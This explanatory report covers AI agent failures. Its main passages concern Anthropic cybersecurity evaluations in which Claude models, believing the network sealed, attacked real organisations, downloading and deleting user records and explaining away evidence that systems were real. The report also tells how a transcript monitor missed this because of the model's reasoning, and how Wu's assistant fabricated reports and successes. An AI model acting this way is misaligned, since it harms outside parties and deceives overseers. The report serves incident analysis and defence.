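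Saving a setting only helps if the settings file survives. Traces' *Analysis of Issue #1054* explains how one coding agent erased its users' settings because of a single comma. The settings file uses JSON, a strict text format that doesn't allow a comma after the last entry. A user who left one there could lose their chosen model and their list of forbidden commands.

1. The agent starts and can't read the file. It logs a warning and continues with empty settings.
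2. It then tries to save one routine value, the version number of the last changelog.
3. To keep the user's other settings, the save function reads the file again, fails again and again gets an empty result.
4. It adds the version number to the empty settings and writes them over the user's file.

The new file is valid JSON, so the next start produces no warning. The user's model setting and list of forbidden commands are gone, and the remaining evidence is a line in an old log. The fix proposed in the analysis is for the agent to remember that it failed to read the file and refuse to write to it.

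The same fault can come from outside the agent. *Claude Code Tool Manager* is a separate program that edits the settings of six coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex. The release notes by tylergraydev, in *claude-code-tool-manager v2.1.3*, describe how it replaced a user's entire settings file if it could not parse it, for example because the file contained comments. In this case the coding tool's own log would probably contain nothing, because the tool did not do the writing. The program now refuses to overwrite such files, reports an error and makes a backup. (Agents can also overwrite their own control files, as Wu's personal assistant did.)

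Spec Kit's command-line tool overwrote users' editor settings when they set it up or upgraded it. RbBtSn0w (2026) proposed a fix in *feat(cli): polite deep merge for settings.json and support JSONC*.

An overwritten file and a changed default can look the same to the user, since in both cases the agent starts to behave differently after an update. An overwritten file contained the user's choice, so the user can find that choice in an old copy and restore it. A user who relied on the default has no old copy to restore, so they have to find out what the default used to be and save it as a setting of their own.

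A maker is also more to blame for overwriting a user's setting than for changing a default. It may have good reasons to change a default, and someone has to pick one for users who express no preference. Those reasons don't justify deleting a preference that a user did express. Comparing the declared settings with those in force would catch neither problem, because the two match after an overwrite, and a user who relied on the default had declared nothing.

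### What Anthropic promised to change

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to give its automated code reviewer access to more repositories. For every change to the system prompt, it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model and continue to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that could make the model less intelligent will get a longer trial period and reach users gradually. Anthropic also instructed its coding agents, in a CLAUDE.md file, to restrict changes meant for one model to that model.

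These measures are best suited to catching problems like the length limits, which a broader evaluation exposed. They are less certain to catch another fault like the caching bug, which appears only after an hour of inactivity. Staff using the public version would have been more likely to encounter that bug, although the display change hid it there too. Gradual releases limit how many people a bad change reaches, but they also mean that two users may have different settings on the same day, which made the spring complaints hard to interpret.

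Anthropic also promised to explain product decisions in more depth, on a new X account and in GitHub threads. This could help with changed defaults, which the company makes knowingly. It will still depend on users to report faults it has not discovered, and Anthropic says that users' reports and reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

Complaints continued after later releases. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, collects Hacker News comments following Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. One user said an Opus model searched test results for "PASS" and overlooked the failed tests. Other users defended the new releases, and nobody has traced the complaints to a fault in the harness. The complaints are the same kind of evidence Anthropic had in early March, so they can't show whether its new checks work. A count of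 the harmful changes those checks stopped before release would be more informative, but only Anthropic could provide it.

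## Security tests that were connected to the real internet

Some of Anthropic's security tests had a network fault in the same months as the spring changes to Claude Code. Customers noticed those changes because their results got worse, but nobody noticed the fault, since the tests had no customers and their results looked normal. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July 2026, discloses that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests on a network that the testers believed was sealed off from the internet.

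The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, which AI companies use before a release to measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several AI companies, built the environments. Anthropic ran the models without the cyber safeguards it adds to its products, because the safeguards would have hidden what the models can do. Without them, the safety of outside organisations depended on the network being closed off from the internet.

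### What the prompt claimed and what was running

Anthropic's prompt told Claude that its environment was a simulation with no internet access, but some of the machines had a live connection. Anthropic believed the prompt was accurate and writes that Irregular did not know otherwise. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies, but neither company's account identifies the misconfigured setting.

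The route to the internet varied. Opus 4.7's own machine had direct internet access. An unreleased research model could reach the internet only through the machines it had been told to attack, and Mythos 5 gained access with credentials it found inside the exercise. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 used the same route as the research model.

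| Model | What happened in the exercise | How the model explained the outside systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on the intended target | Real, but included in the exercise | It lost access in the run that Anthropic studied most closely |
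| Mythos 5 | It found a way onto the internet early on | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | A sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In the Opus 4.7 case, Irregular had invented a company whose name happened to match a real web domain. The model searched for anything else belonging to its fictional target and found the real company. It downloaded user records and deleted at least one. Mythos 5's actions affected 15 outside systems, including one at a security company whose database it then entered.

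The January incident involved a second fault, this time in Anthropic's own harness. Opus 4.6 recognised that it could no longer complete the task and issued the command to abort, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times. It had correctly reported that the test was broken, but the report had no effect, and the model went on to enter an outside system.

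### Why no check failed

Testers can't be sure that a network is isolated until they try to reach the internet from inside it. Anthropic writes that carefully checking every internet path before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem. The testers could have run a small program on each machine that tried to contact a server they owned, and refused to start the exercise if it succeeded. Running it only on the model's own machine would have exposed the fault in the Opus 4.7 test, but could have missed the fault in the other tests, where the way out led through another machine or needed credentials. To catch those faults, the program would have to run on every machine the model might take over, with any access the model might gain.

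The test results did not reveal the problem either. A model's attacks on a simulated server and on a real one produce the same kind of record, with scans, login attempts and sometimes a stolen password. Failing to find the flag is an ordinary result in a hard exercise, and many normal runs end because they reach a time limit or token budget.

Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that most existing monitoring tools also flag legitimate actions in these exercises, because attacking is the task. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and that customers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. A reviewer who reads only a sample of transcripts, or only the beginning of each, would probably miss the incidents.

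The transcripts contained evidence that the tests were connected to the real internet. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website. Mythos 5 noted that one service "smells like the REAL internet" before deciding that it was simulated. An outside platform automatically removed, within an hour, something Mythos 5 had published, but this did not alert the testers. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything themselves.

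### Six months unnoticed, then found in a day

Anthropic looked for the fault only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem on 21 July. OpenAI said its models had broken out of a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations.

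The earliest of those three incidents was in April. The January incident extends the period to about six months, although Anthropic does not say whether the connection was open throughout. The research model's notes give the date on its systems as June 2026, so the route that Opus 4.6 used in January was apparently still available about five months later.

Anthropic searched for such cases in July but missed the January incident. It had relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents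 and no others of similar severity.

The July figures come to 6 runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of the danger because most runs never gave a model both an open connection and a task it could not finish. Anthropic does not say how many did.

### Meta, Google and Irregular's account

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, had entered outside organisations' systems during tests with Irregular. The OpenAI case appears to be separate from the Hugging Face attack, because Irregular insisted that its cases did not involve a "sandbox escape". The AI companies blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular, which replied that no issues remained open. In September, Google disclosed a case involving Irregular.

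Irregular says the incident with the matching company name involved several of its customers, so models from more than one AI company had the same real domain as a target. This could explain why Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the system that seemed to have been created by earlier test participants, though Anthropic's other three runs could also have created them.

Irregular and Anthropic differ on how widespread the fault was. Irregular writes that the issue originated in a single scenario and that all later disclosures refer to the issue Anthropic reported on 30 July. Anthropic writes that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, and the January case involved another. The accounts may differ because Irregular focuses on the matching name, while Anthropic counts every test with an open connection. Irregular says it waited until all the relevant customers had commented,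 but its post was online by mid-August, before Google's disclosure and Anthropic's fourth incident. Its claim about a single cause therefore can't be used to tell whether those cases share that cause.

The companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target. Anthropic says its prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Both can be true, because telling a model where a target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. But Irregular's version makes the models look more at fault, because they went beyond the addresses they had been given.

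Even so, Irregular concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, because the real domain was poorly protected and most leading models could have entered it. That argument is about the models' ability, not whether they should have noticed that they were attacking a real company.

### How far the configuration explains the attacks

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had instructions to attack, and those instructions misstated where the models were. These exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing company website is weak evidence that the company exists. BTW Media argues on similar grounds that network controls should prevent any contact with real systems, whether or not the model can recognise them.

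Anthropic's later experiments partly support this view. The researchers took transcripts of the incidents, changed a detail and let the same model continue. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly harmless reading of public pages. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced the rate to zero. A line in the original prompt stating which systems were in scope might have prevented this incident despite the open connection.

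The research model also behaved much better when Anthropic changed its instructions to include a command for ending a broken task without penalty. In replays that started just after its target had shut down, the model used the command every time within four turns. Neither result required changing the model.

### How far the models should have recognised real systems

By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

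The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic gave a separate copy of the model each tool result from the incident without the history, and the copy judged 79% of these results to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise a real system but rarely did so during the task.

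Recognizing that the internet might be real did not necessarily stop Mythos 5. At the point where it was about to commit to its harmful plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from taking its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

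The research model looked better in July, because it had stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. When Anthropic replayed the moment in September, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. Anthropic points out that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the attack could have continued indefinitely.

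The length and handling of the session may also have affected the models' judgement. The researchers paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers. The share dropped to between 5% and 25%, then to nearly zero after the harness compacted the session, and stayed there while the model did most of its damage. After another compaction it jumped to about 40%. Anthropic reports these sudden changes but did not test their cause. The drop to nearly zero could have happened because the summary recorded "simulated internet" as a fact and left out the earlier doubts.

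Instructions also lost their effect quickly. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last in the input, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. A scope rule in the prompt would have helped, but it might not have been enough for this model in runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours.

These experiments have limits. Anthropic was investigating its own models, relied heavily on other models to classify the answers, and found that the wording of a question could change the response. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence of unspoken doubts. The internet in simulated versions of the incident is also fake, so a model that concludes this is correct.

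The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately enabled internet access in one of its tests, so the harmful behaviour there did not depend on an accidental connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that telling the model a real person was affected did not reduce its rate of attacks in AISI's follow-up.

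The four incidents could not have happened without the open connection, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. The false statement in the prompt makes the models' early mistakes understandable, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 continued after hours of contrary evidence. It does not excuse Opus 4.7 at all, because that model had identified the company as real and never checked whether it had permission.

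### Training and the newer models

Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but its choice of which version to release probably contributed. It had trained two versions, one of which practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded behaviour was accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one, which it now considers a mistake. Also, many training environments are simulations, which may teach models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

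Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs of a simulated exercise based on the incidents, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The software running the exercise actively tried to provoke such actions, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further improvement in November. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

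The new model also suspected more often than most earlier models that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests. Suspecting a test could make a model behave well in an evaluation, but it could also lead the model to cause harm on a real network. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that the environment was fake.

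### Changes to the tests and the monitoring

Anthropic has added live monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. In trials on the incident transcripts, they reliably caught the behaviour. An existing monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

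Anthropic has also set requirements for outside firms that test its models without safeguards, and its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and plans to document each test's setup with its customers. Irregular also wants to recheck fictional names before every run, since somebody could register a matching domain between runs. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

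Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In August, METR (2026) wrote that it had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

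The live monitors respond after a model has probed its limits or found a connection. Testing every machine before the exercise starts would find the same fault without relying on a model to discover it. It would also work when a model concludes that the internet is simulated.

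## One personal assistant and its 22 silent incidents

*When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu's June 2026 study, covers 22 incidents from eight weeks of running Wu's personal assistant, which is built on OpenClaw. Each incident has a postmortem that traces the fault to its cause, and Wu counts at least 28 silent failures across the 22. Wu found most of the assistant's faults by reading the messages it sent, whereas Anthropic had to search millions of old transcripts to find out how often its tests had reached the internet.

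The assistant runs on a Mac mini and sends its results to WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect research papers, write daily digests, look for connections among stored notes and back up files. The system can use models from eight providers. Wu placed a proxy between the models and OpenClaw. This program limits which tools the model can call and repairs malformed calls.

By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code in isolation, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the system follows its own written rules. Wu writes that these all passed during most of the incidents, but many of them can't have existed when the early incidents occurred. On 7 April, Wu reported 610 unit tests and 28 governance checks, and the system was changing fast. *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine* (Wu, 2026) describes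 six new versions in 11 days.

Wu develops and operates the assistant with Claude, which also helped write the postmortems and the paper. The paper discloses this, and the postmortems, tests and checks are public, so outsiders can recount them. They have some reason to do so, because Wu claimed 12 months of production use in an April post, while according to the study, production began in March 2026. The later date is more plausible because OpenClaw only came out in November 2025, according to IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a Singapore government guide to deploying OpenClaw responsibly.

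### Five classes of fault

Wu sorts the incidents by how the fault worked.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Environment | Code that works on the development machine fails on the one that runs the assistant | A monitoring program died and stayed dead for 7 days, because nothing monitored it |
| B. Design assumptions | Code relies on something that is not always true | A program expected a fixed number of lines per item; when the model left one out, users got a message with a separator line as its title |
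| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | The system registers an error, then drops it or strips out the cause | An alert gave only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| D. Chained fabrication | An error ends up in the input of a later step, which produces believable output from it | A digest described an industry crisis that never happened |
| E. Omitted operations and blind diagnostics | Someone skips a step outside the code, or a diagnostic tool gives false reassurance | A finished job never ran because it was not in the schedule |

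Class E is the largest, with eight incidents, and class D has four. Wu and Claude assigned the classes without an independent reader, and some incidents could fit another class. For example, Wu puts the HEARTBEAT.md incident in class E, but it also fits class B, because the agent used one of the harness's control files as a notepad. The classes are more useful as a list of mechanisms to look for than as a measure of how common each one is.

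Class B also helps explain why so many passing tests gave little protection. Whoever writes a test often makes the same assumption as whoever wrote the code. In one incident, 12 tests passed on input that used a heading style the real system never produced, while the assistant was sending its user three blocks of messages instead of four.

### A control file that emptied every reply

In OpenClaw, a heartbeat is a prompt sent to the model at regular intervals. Every 30 minutes by default, the harness instructs the model to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. An owner who wants the agent to check a mailbox twice an hour can put that in the file. The harness removes HEARTBEAT_OK before it delivers a reply, so the owner doesn't get a message every half hour when nothing needs attention.

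On Wu's assistant, this arrangement went wrong as follows:

1. The agent finished handling an alert and wrote "task complete" notes into HEARTBEAT.md.
2. The file was no longer empty, which switched on the heartbeat procedure.
3. The user sent ordinary messages. The model applied the procedure to them and answered each one with the code word alone.
4. The harness removed the code word, which left nothing to deliver.

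For 13 hours, the user got no reply to any message. Wu does not explain in detail why the procedure affected ordinary conversation. One likely reason is that OpenClaw loads HEARTBEAT.md into the model's input along with other workspace files, so the notes were there in every exchange, not only at the half-hourly wake-up.

According to OpenClaw's documentation from January, when it was still called Clawdbot, the harness strips the code word if it appears at the start or end of an ordinary reply, and logs a verbose message. People normally turn on verbose logging only when they are already looking for a fault. A monitor would have found nothing wrong, since the process was running and the model answered every request. But a user whose question gets no answer will notice eventually, which probably explains why this silence was much shorter than most of the others.

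Wu fixed this by blocking the agent from writing to HEARTBEAT.md. When the model tries, the proxy intercepts the call and writes a placeholder containing only comments. This is harmless because, according to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, OpenClaw skips the heartbeat calls when the file contains only comments and headings. The owner can no longer ask the agent to add a recurring task to the file, but the block is more dependable than a rule in AGENTS.md against such edits.

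### A finished job that never ran

In spring 2026, Wu added an analysis job called `kb_deep_dive`, which should have run at 22:30 each evening. The code was complete and tested, and the system's job list marked the job as enabled.

However, the job list does not start jobs itself. On a Mac, a system scheduler called cron starts programs according to its own table, the crontab, and nobody ran the command to add the new job to that table. According to Wu, two evening runs did not happen, and after 48 hours the user noticed that the analysis had not arrived.

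Three weaknesses in the system's checks helped hide the omission. The pre-release inspection program could receive two different warnings about a mismatch between the list and the crontab, but it searched for only one. The command for adding a job did not check whether the addition had succeeded, and a faulty comparison could make it report success after the crontab had rejected a new entry. Finally, because the job never started, it left no log containing an error.

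If nobody ran the command, its faulty success message can't have misled anyone this time. But if someone had tried to add the job and the crontab update had failed, the message would have hidden the error, causing a second silent failure.

The two accounts also differ on who was supposed to remember the step. According to the study, it was a human, but Wu writes in the May article that the process had depended on Claude Code remembering to run the command after each code change. If the article is right, the coding agent may have lost or overlooked a standing instruction, like the agents in the compaction experiments. Neither account includes what was in the agent's input at the time.

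Wu then built a program that regularly compares the job list with the crontab. For a week it could only raise alerts, and it found all 36 listed jobs in the crontab. After that, Wu let it add missing entries itself, at first in a trial mode that only printed what it would have changed.

The same program also compares other lists with what is running. In Wu's sample output from May, the system declared seven model providers, but only two were available because the other five lacked API keys. A program can't obtain those keys itself, so Wu set that comparison to warn permanently and leave the decision to the operator.

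The repair program also caused incidents. Because of a mismatch in how it recognised entries, it added a duplicate to the crontab that came back three times. Wu counts three incidents in total that arose from letting an audit change the system it was auditing. The rule is now that audits report differences and do not repair them.

On 7 April, Wu found 22 differences between declared and runtime state in a single investigation. These are separate from the study's 22 incidents. The job list scheduled a digest of new papers for 8:00 and 20:00, but the crontab still had an older schedule that ran it every three hours, and a digest at 4:00 a.m. woke Wu up. The configuration also limited each request to 12 tools, but the code that selected the tools never used that setting, so every request included 18. The existing checks tested whether entries existed, but not whether they were correct.

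### Sixty-seven checks that ran no code

Wu used governance checks to address these differences. Each check pairs a rule with a short piece of Python code that tests it. For the limit of 12 tools, the code passes the full list of allowed tools through the filter and raises an error if more than 12 remain.

A separate program reads the rules from a file and runs the code for each rule's checks. It looked for that code in a field with a particular name, but 67 checks, belonging to 21 rules, had their code in a different field. For each of these checks, the program ran an empty piece of code and recorded a pass, because empty code can't raise an error.

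Wu's team of two discovered the fault when they added a new rule. They break each new rule on purpose to confirm that its check fails. This time the check passed with the rule broken, and the cause turned out to affect 67 checks.

Wu writes that the empty checks had passed for months, but none of them can have been running for more than about nine weeks, because the first governance checks date from 7 April. On 9 April there were still only 36 checks in total, so at least 31 of the 67 empty ones were added later. By the final count, the 67 were 8% of all checks, but the 21 rules they were meant to test were 23% of the system's 90 rules. Wu does not say whether the system broke any of those rules while their checks were empty.

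Another fault was that the summary at the end of each audit counted only checks with the status "fail". If the code for a check crashed, the check got the status "error" and the summary left it out, so an audit with many crashed checks could still report that all rules held. Both faults arose because the software treated a check that produced no result as one that had passed.

### How an error loses its cause

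An evening digest failed two days in a row, and each time the alert gave the reason as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", a general code for a server that got an invalid response from another server. The digest actually failed because the system had stopped using its main model provider after repeated failures, and daytime jobs had used up the fallback provider's free quota.

The fallback provider's response contained this explanation. It disappeared in three steps on the way to the user.

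| Component | What it received | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, which connects the system to the providers | A response that explained the used-up quota | A 502 error, with the explanation in the body |
| Proxy | The 502 error and its body | The short description of the error, because it never read the body |
| Script that writes the digest | The short description | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

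Each step is common programming practice. A developer who tests the proxy alone would see it receive an error and report one. But someone reading the alert will probably look for a broken server or network, when the fix is to move some daytime jobs, pay for a larger quota or repair the connection to the main provider.

Wu counts this as a silent failure, even though an alert arrived on both days, because the alert contained nothing the user could act on. Wu estimates that reasonable people could disagree on these grounds about two or three of the 22 incidents. The remedy is for each component to include the original cause when it passes on an error. This matters more in an agent system than in ordinary software because the next recipient of a vague error may be a language model.

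### A platform crisis that never happened

One of the assistant's nightly jobs, called "dream", looks for connections across about 290 stored notes. A model first goes through the notes in portions and extracts what seems important. The job saves these extracts in a cache, and a second model call combines them into a report. One night this went wrong step by step:

1. Text from a web page contained half of a two-part Unicode character, which is not valid by itself.
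2. The script failed on that character while writing its request to the model, and it sent off an incomplete request.
3. The adapter rejected the request with an HTTP 400 error, which means that the request was malformed.
4. The script's logging function printed the error message to standard output, the channel from which the calling program collected the extracts.
5. The calling program took the message for an extract and saved it. The cache filled up with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
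6. The second model call received these lines with a request to find patterns across different fields. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
7. The system sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. Wu calls this kind of failure *fail-plausible*. The system does not report the error, and a model turns it into fluent, believable text that reaches the user as a normal result. In a gray failure, the user notices a fault that the monitor misses, but here the user has a report they have no reason to doubt.

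Wu's description of the failure as lying to the user can only be a figure of speech. The model received error messages labelled as notes about technology, with an instruction to find a theme in them, and nothing in the incident suggests that it recognised them as errors. Wu explains the theme by saying that trouble at a platform is the most likely story to fit a set of error codes. That is reasonable, but Wu did not test it by running the same input again.

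Programs have a second output channel, standard error, for log messages like these. Wu's most important repair was to send the messages there, which took three characters (`>&2`). Wu also made the script remove invalid characters before it writes a request, and added a warning to the second call's prompt against treating error messages as content.

The three other incidents in this class are less dramatic, but they show different routes to the same result.

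- *An invented instruction.* The system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the user asked about software architecture 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert. It told the user to change a macOS privacy setting for cron.
- *An invented success.* A weekly review called a model, and the call failed. A fallback script then filled the review with leftover headings and recorded in the status file that a model had written it. The result passed casual inspection for weeks.
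- *An invented release.* A digest job received a list of recent papers close to the user's own project, with no label to explain why the list was there. The model concluded that the project must have been released, and announced a version number that existed only in an internal changelog.

The privacy setting later proved relevant to a real fault in the backups. Wu still counts the advice as a fabrication, because the model had no evidence for it at the time.

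The invented success is a counterexample to Wu's view that class D is unique to systems with language models. A plain script produced the headings and the false status, and any reporting system with a careless fallback could do the same. But a language model can produce a suitable story for almost any input, while a script can produce only the false output that someone wrote into it.

Independent evidence on OpenClaw also suggests that a failed run can look like finished work. *WildClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of long, realistic agent tasks, analyzes failures from 300 OpenClaw runs with five models. Failed runs produced wrong or partial results more often than no result, and many of these results looked plausible but missed key requirements. The causes in the run records included missing software, failed calls to outside services and lack of time. The benchmark finds these failures automatically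 because it scores each result against the task's requirements, but someone reading a daily digest has nothing to check it against.

Wu also added prompts that prohibit particular kinds of invention, including exact phrases from past incidents, and labels that mark how reliable each source is. Afterwards, certain patterns in the nightly report, such as long causal chains and claims that one thing necessarily follows from another, became 53 to 92% less frequent. These figures measure only wording, and a model can still describe a crisis that never happened without using those patterns. Wu treats the prompts as the last line of defence, after keeping error messages out of the input.

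### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu found that nearly every incident had three separate parts. The *trigger* is the event that sets it off, such as the malformed character. The *amplifier* is the flaw in the design that lets the damage spread, and the *concealer* is whatever keeps people from seeing it. The scheme fits the four main incidents fairly well:

| Incident | Trigger | Amplifier | Concealer |
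|---|---|---|---|
| Empty replies | The agent wrote notes into HEARTBEAT.md | OpenClaw treats text in that file as instructions | The harness removes the code word from replies |
| Missing job | Nobody added the job to the crontab | Nothing connected the job list to the crontab | A job that never starts leaves no log |
| Empty checks | Someone put the code in the wrong field | The program accepted checks without code | Empty code counts as a pass |
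| Invented crisis | A web page contained a malformed character | Log messages went into the same channel as results | The report contained no sign of an error |

The division shows where a repair will last. If Wu had only deleted the malformed character, the next failed request would have put its error message into the cache in the same way. The possible triggers are unlimited and many come from outside the system, but the amplifiers and concealers are part of it, so its developers can remove them. According to Wu, every fault that came back had been repaired only at the trigger.

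In one example that took just two days, Wu's team repaired a script that used a Python module without importing it, and an automated tool then inserted new code with the same mistake into eight other scripts. All eight had a guard that let the job continue if the new code failed, so they skipped the validation that the code was supposed to perform, and every test still passed. The guard kept the job running because most people would prefer a digest without one of its checks to no digest at all, but it also concealed the failure, which it could have avoided by sending an alert.

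The three parts are not always easy to tell apart. In the case of the missing job, one could call the forgotten command the trigger, or call the procedure the flaw because its last step was manual. Wu and Claude assigned the parts after each incident, when they already knew the cause. The scheme is therefore a way to organise a postmortem, and it has not been tested as a way to find faults beforehand.

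### How long the silences lasted

The study gives a range from 13 hours to 60 days, but neither end is exact. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage, shorter than the stated minimum, in OpenClaw's gateway, the component that passes messages in and out. Three alarms should have reported it. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the first, even on the emergency channel. The second, a separate program, detected the outage but only logged a warning. The third, a restart script, reported success without checking whether the gateway was working again.

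The 60-day incident was a backup to an external disk that kept failing with a permission error. Over several weeks, Wu considered six explanations, including the disk's format, file ownership and a loose connection, but the data ruled out each one. The cause was a macOS privacy rule that stops programs started by cron from reading or writing certain locations, such as external disks, unless the owner grants them full disk access.

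The investigation took so long partly because the same rule applied to the diagnostic tools. When macOS refused them access, they returned empty output, and the investigation record listed the empty output as normal. The operating system's log finally showed the refusals. The tools now record refused access separately from an empty result.

Wu spent weeks testing explanations for the backup failure, so somebody must have known about it for much of the 60 days, which the study elsewhere calls an investigation. The 60 days therefore measure how long the fault went unexplained, and it went unnoticed for less time than that. This weakens Wu's estimate that silent failures take 10 to 100 times as long to notice as to repair, because in the longest case most of the effort went into finding the cause of a known fault.

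Wu concludes that how long a failure stays silent depends on where the fault is, not on how complicated the code is. Faults inside a single program usually surface at the next test or the next run. Those that lasted for weeks were in places that no test covered, such as the operating system's permissions, the monitoring of the monitors, or the gap between a list and what was running. The individual parts were simple, such as a file link, one line in a list or a default value, but the incidents came from combinations that nobody had thought to test.

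The long silences are consistent with this, but the way the cases were selected favours it. If a test immediately caught a fault inside one program, that fault never became an incident, so the study contains few such faults for comparison. Failures that were still silent when the study ended may also have lasted longer than any it recorded.

### Who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Wu quotes remarks such as "this digest looks shallow". Wu describes the study's shares as qualitative, so the figure is an estimate; it would be about 15 of the 22 incidents. Unit tests caught almost none, but Wu acknowledges that this follows from how the cases were collected, because a fault that a test caught no longer counted as a silent incident.

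Wu's April posts include further examples. On 8 April, the user said that no notices about new computer science papers had arrived for three days. Three scheduled jobs had started without their usual settings, so they sent their WhatsApp messages to a placeholder phone number. No log contained an error. A search of the scripts then found 51 places where the message-sending code discarded any error it got back.

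The 70% probably depends a good deal on what this assistant does. It mainly sends messages to one attentive person, who built the system and knows what each message should look like. A coding agent's user, by contrast, may never look at a file that the agent was supposed to leave alone. Even here, reading the output did not always reveal a failure, since the review made up of leftover headings went unnoticed for weeks.

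Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and writes that this still finds more problems than the automated checks. A model also reviews the previous day's messages. This review has found real problems, including an invented claim, but it initially had a file path bug. It also once reported a truncation that had not occurred, because the model saw only samples of the output.

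### What the audit could have prevented

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks already in place could have caught each one, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop it from happening again.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have prevented it | 0 of 15 |
| Existing checks gave a partial warning | 2 of 15 |
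| New checks block at least half of such cases | 13 of 15 |
| Nobody had thought of checking for this kind of fault | 12 of 15 |

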